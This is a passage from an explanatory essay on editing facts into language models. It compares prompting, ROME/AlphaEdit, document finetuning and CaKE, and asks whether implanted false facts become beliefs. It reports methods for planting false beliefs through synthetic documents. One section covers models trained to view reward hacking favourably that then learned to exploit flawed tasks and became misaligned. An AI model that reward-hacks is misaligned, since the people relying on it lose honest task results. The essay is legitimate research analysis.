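The worked examples came from MQuAKE itself, so on that benchmark they showed the form of reasoning the model needed. But even with the new fact in its prompt, Vicuna (a chat model built on LLaMA) got about four in five of the MQuAKE questions wrong, and most of the improvement came from adding examples of how to reason. A model can therefore have a fact's content fully available and still miss what follows from it, so a failed ripple after a ROME edit doesn't by itself show that the content was missing.

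### Supposition and belief

People can suppose something without believing it. Someone who supposes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will conclude that it is in Italy and a long way from the Louvre, just as someone who believed it would. A prompt that begins "Imagine that" is an instruction to suppose, so a high score on a ripple test may show only that the model is good at supposing.

The two attitudes sometimes have different consequences. Someone who learns that the tower is in Rome has to explain the photographs of it beside the Seine, and might decide that they are fakes. Someone who imagines that Eiffel built it in Rome should conclude that the photographs would have shown the Tiber. Both attitudes lead to the same answers about the tower's country or the local language, so questions about those don't distinguish them.

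Suppositions and beliefs are easier to tell apart by what ends them. People drop a supposition when someone asks what is really true, and usually also when acting on it would do harm. A belief still guides their answers in both situations. A test for belief therefore needs to create such situations as well as ask about the claim's consequences.

### Training on documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied both kinds of test to three ways of introducing a fact: prompting, AlphaEdit and document training. Document training, which the papers call synthetic document finetuning, finetunes a model on many generated documents that treat the new fact as true. The main experiments used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and 24 false facts of four grades:

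| Grade | Facts | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Earlier events | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Blatantly false | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

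For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background, supporting reasoning and possible implications. Each method used this description differently:

- For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- For AlphaEdit, they cut the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject, an old object and a new object.
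- For document training, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and academic papers. The researchers finetuned Llama on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers measured how far each fact spread with three kinds of task. One of the blatantly false facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test this fact, they might ask the edited model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one.

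Prompting and document training both did well on these tasks, except on some of the blatantly false facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. Thibodeau's edit to "cheese", by contrast, did not affect "fromage".

### What happens under pressure

Prompting looked much like document training on the tests of consequences, but the two differed when the models were pressed to reject the false fact. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its finetuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

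Prompted models often stopped asserting the inserted claim, while document-trained models mostly kept asserting it unless it was blatantly false. In one example, after the warning about false finetuning, the document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

To see how a model behaves when it pretends, researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then created situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model used the false fact much less often than the document-trained model. We would expect this if the pretending model was only supposing the fact was true and the document-trained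 model believed it.

A related experiment shows that training on a false fact doesn't always produce this result. The researchers finetuned a model on conversations that followed an instruction to pretend the fact was true. When they removed the instruction, the model stopped giving the false answers. But when they labelled training documents as false, training on them worked as well as before, except on blatantly false facts.

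Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. Its answers did not consistently move towards the truth, and it switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers point out that such models may not have been trained to question what they already accept, so this result is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems.

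Document-trained models gave the false answer much less often when a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. For most kinds of fact, a detailed false account changed the unedited model's answers by a similar amount. Implanted facts therefore seem about as easy to revise with evidence as ordinary ones. This gives some support to counting them as beliefs on Helton's view, which requires beliefs to be open to revision, although both models may simply have deferred to whatever the search returned.

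### The failure on blatantly false facts

Document training was much less reliable when a fact contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. This looks like either a fragmented belief or a habit that the model drops when something draws attention to it.

The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted success well, explaining nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. Entrenched beliefs should behave roughly this way under belief-revision theory. More varied text also helped. For a false claim about a common programming practice, the model gave the false answer 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

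A person would resist these facts too, so a model's resistance isn't evidence against the view that document training changes beliefs. But that resistance limits what the comparison can show about ROME. None of the 24 facts is about a famous building being in a different city, and "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would probably count as blatantly false. Document training may therefore be weakest on the kind of fact that people use to illustrate failed ripples.

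### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models represent implanted facts the same way they represent true ones. They trained probes on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied them to statements of each implanted fact and the truth it replaced. After document training, the probes usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, except for the blatantly false facts.

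Prompting had the same effect, even though prompted models often dropped the fact under pressure. These probes therefore seem to detect what a model is treating as true at the moment, which could be something it is only supposing.

In a stricter test, the researchers used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not implanted, then trained each probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the traces of generated documents. They call this adversarial probing because it searches for any direction in the activations that still marks an implanted falsehood as false.

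The adversarial probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five earlier events. No simple probe of this kind could distinguish these false facts from true ones, which is about the strongest evidence the method could give that the model held them like ordinary knowledge.

To see why the probes caught some facts, the researchers examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder. They found that it relied partly on features for false statements and partly on features for "what if" scenarios. The "what if" features would fit the idea that the model stores the fact more like a supposition. The probe also used features for how normal or conventional something is, and the generated documents contained many more words of surprise than ordinary web text. A probe could therefore separate a fact the model believes from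 other facts because of how the documents described it.

### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit is built to change single fact triples, but this comparison gave it claims taken from longer descriptions. A claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the year, state and topic identifies it, but makes the edit's subject longer and its key noisier. Claims from the same description also tend to share subjects, so their edits can interfere with each other.

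Slocum and colleagues discuss the problem of context in an appendix and tried to reduce it. They found that short subjects and objects worked best, and they tested increasing numbers of rewrites for each claim, which brought no consistent improvement. So AlphaEdit didn't fail just because it received too few edits. But the experiment doesn't show how it would have done on a fact that fits in one triple. (They also describe AlphaEdit as changing the first matrix of the MLP block, whereas ROME and its successors change the second. This may only be a slip in the description.)

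In another appendix, the researchers test whether document training succeeds merely by repeating the fact. They kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the same description. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for questions that required the model to use the fact elsewhere. The variety of the texts therefore mattered more to the spread of the fact than the number of repetitions.

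The rank of the change doesn't explain the difference either. ROME's update has rank one, and document training limited to a rank-one change in each weight matrix worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. However, this kind of finetuning usually changes matrices in many layers, while ROME changes only one matrix, so the location of the change could still explain the difference.

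Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *CaKE*, testing AlphaEdit and ordinary LoRA finetuning on the same MQuAKE edits. On Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, both methods scored about 66% on the single facts in each chain. On the multi-step questions, finetuning scored 27.6% and AlphaEdit 10.1%, compared with 27.0% for the unedited model. So although recall was equal, AlphaEdit lost most of the model's ability to combine facts, while finetuning preserved it. Shi found that AlphaEdit did better than finetuning when the edited fact came first in the chain, so the ranking depends on the questions. But even this result supports the view that the method, not the model's capacity, determines which consequences follow from an edit.

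### Recall or inference

The other objection to document training is that the model may have memorized the consequences from the documents instead of inferring them. The descriptions included implications of each fact, and the 40,000 documents expanded on them. If one document said that bakery ovens wear out quickly at 450°F, the model's high estimate of maintenance costs would come from memory.

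The published transcripts partly support this objection. One of the subtle falsehoods is that traders unconsciously choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios. A user asked the document-trained model whether a finance degree should include psychology. It recommended doing so and cited an invented researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that had improved its predictions by 23%. All three come from the original description, so the model recalled its reasons, although the advice itself might be an inference.

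In another transcript, the models estimated the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The document-trained model gave $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The last two estimates were almost the same, although the prompted model had mentioned the false theory as a reason for the growth of such programmes and the AlphaEdit model had not. The estimate alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model believes.

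The judge's instructions make this problem worse. For estimates, an answer must include specific details from the false description to count as evidence of belief. For questions about causes, an answer that mentions none of those details usually counts as belief in the truth. A model that repeats details could therefore score higher than one that draws the right conclusion from the description in its own words.

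Edits spread further when the training documents are more varied, which is some evidence that the model infers the consequences of an edit. But varied documents are also likely to state more of those consequences. A direct test would be to remove every document that states a consequence in the benchmark and train the model again on the rest.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) avoided the problem differently in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts at once. Each document followed a prompt that contained its false fact in a tagged section. They then put a new false fact in the tagged section. The model had read no documents about this fact, so it could not have memorised the fact's consequences from them.

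One new fact was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One test question was a request for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that took account of the altitude. On questions about causes and on rough estimates, the model used new facts nearly as often as models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about the fact, except for events after the end of the training data. A model can therefore perform this well without recall, although the models trained on their own documents may still have relied on it.

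But in this experiment, as with "Imagine that", the prompt states the fact. The unedited model often used the fact too, but its answers almost always mentioned that it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if it uses the fact without mentioning the prompt. By that measure, scores on simple questions rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Some of that rise could come from the model learning not to mention the prompt.

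The researchers looked for evidence inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely later. In the unedited model, a false fact in the tag brought up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, the false fact brought up these words no more than a true fact did. Yet the trained model gave up the fact under challenge more readily than models with their own documents did. The researchers say they use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes.

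Training on documents about a single fact also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability. Slocum and colleagues found that models brought up the implanted fact in answers where it didn't belong, though less often when training included the web pages and a special marker before each document. So document training spreads a fact further than ROME does, but the effects aren't limited to what follows from the fact.

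### Beliefs that should shape later learning

A belief also affects how a person interprets later experience, and ripple tests don't measure this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. The models described it favourably afterwards. The researchers then trained the models on tasks with exploitable flaws, and the models learned to exploit them.

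In earlier work, models that learned to exploit tasks also began to misbehave more widely, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. Telling a model during this training that the exploits are acceptable prevents the wider misbehaviour. If the documents had changed what the models believed about reward hacking, they should have helped prevent it too, but the models still became strongly misaligned.

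Jose and Stastny conclude that document training reliably shapes later learning when it adds a new association, but does so less reliably when it has to override an old one. This resembles the override reading of ROME. Their case concerns an attitude to a practice more than a plain fact, so the result may not carry over to facts such as a building's location. But it shows that a model can give all the expected answers while an older association still governs how it learns.

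More tests of the same kind may not settle the matter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that to check whether document training has given a model a belief, researchers have to use the same methods as for any other belief. They still have to rule out role-play and answers that change with the context.

### Methods built to spread an edit

If ordinary edits fail because their objective doesn't cover the consequences of the new fact, an obvious remedy is to train for those consequences directly. Yao and colleagues first examined how unedited models answer two-step questions. While a model was answering a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced its internal representation of France with one of China. The answer changed as expected, in this example to the renminbi, in 85% of cases in Llama 3 and 97% in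 Qwen2.5.

The researchers also examined questions that Llama 3 got wrong although it knew both facts. Where the model never used the second fact in a chain, they could detect the intermediate entity at the end of the question in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 67.8% for questions it answered correctly. The information often failed to reach the place where the model had to use it.

Their editing method, CaKE, therefore trains the model on small puzzles that require it to use the new fact in the middle of a chain. To avoid giving away the consequences that the benchmark tests, the puzzles use temporary, made-up properties. After an edit to Japan's capital, for example, a puzzle might say that Japan is coloured green and ask for the capital of the green country. The model has to work out which country is meant and then recall the new capital without its name beside the question. Scores on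 the original MQuAKE set, in percent, were:

| Model and method | Single facts | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before editing | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, before editing | 75.6 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, LoRA finetuning | 93.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, CaKE | 93.5 | 65.4 |

The puzzles don't state the benchmark's answers about anyone's country, including Eddie Mathews's, so CaKE's improvement is hard to explain as recall of those answers. In the larger model, though, ordinary finetuning already produced most of the improvement.

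In *PropMEND*, Liu and colleagues adapted MEND, which uses a second network to edit the model. They trained that network so that the edited model would correctly answer questions about a new fact's consequences. The fact can be given as ordinary text, and the network changes lower layers than the top three, which MEND edits by default. After training, the network can edit in a new fact without being given its consequences, because it has learned from other facts how to make changes that spread.

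### Integration or imitation

On Lewis's account, a state is a belief if it plays the role of a belief, so training a model to spread its edits doesn't by itself mean that the model is only imitating a believer. People also learn to reason by practice, as Feng and colleagues found that models do.

A model might have learned only to answer the kinds of question it practised, such as those about capitals or citizenship. It would then pass MQuAKE but still accept the negation of the new fact, or plan a trip to the wrong city. To find out whether a model has integrated the new fact or is only imitating its training examples, researchers should leave whole kinds of consequence, including some relations, out of training and then test the model on them.

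After editing with CaKE, Llama 3 answered more than twice as many multi-step questions about the edited facts as it had about the original facts. Either the edited facts became better integrated than facts from ordinary training, or CaKE's training puzzles made the model better at multi-step questions in general. Testing the edited model on unedited facts would provide a baseline for distinguishing these explanations. If the puzzles created the connections between facts, CaKE's success shows that the model can learn such connections, but not that the original fact ever had them.

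Editing a model to place Japan in Africa was a way to check whether it derives the continent of the next Olympic Games, and a similar edit would work here. After training a model on documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, researchers could train it to place Rome in France and ask again which country the tower is in. If the model still answers "Italy", the second edit may simply have missed the copy of Rome's location that the model uses for this inference, so researchers should also ask about other buildings in Rome that the documents left out.
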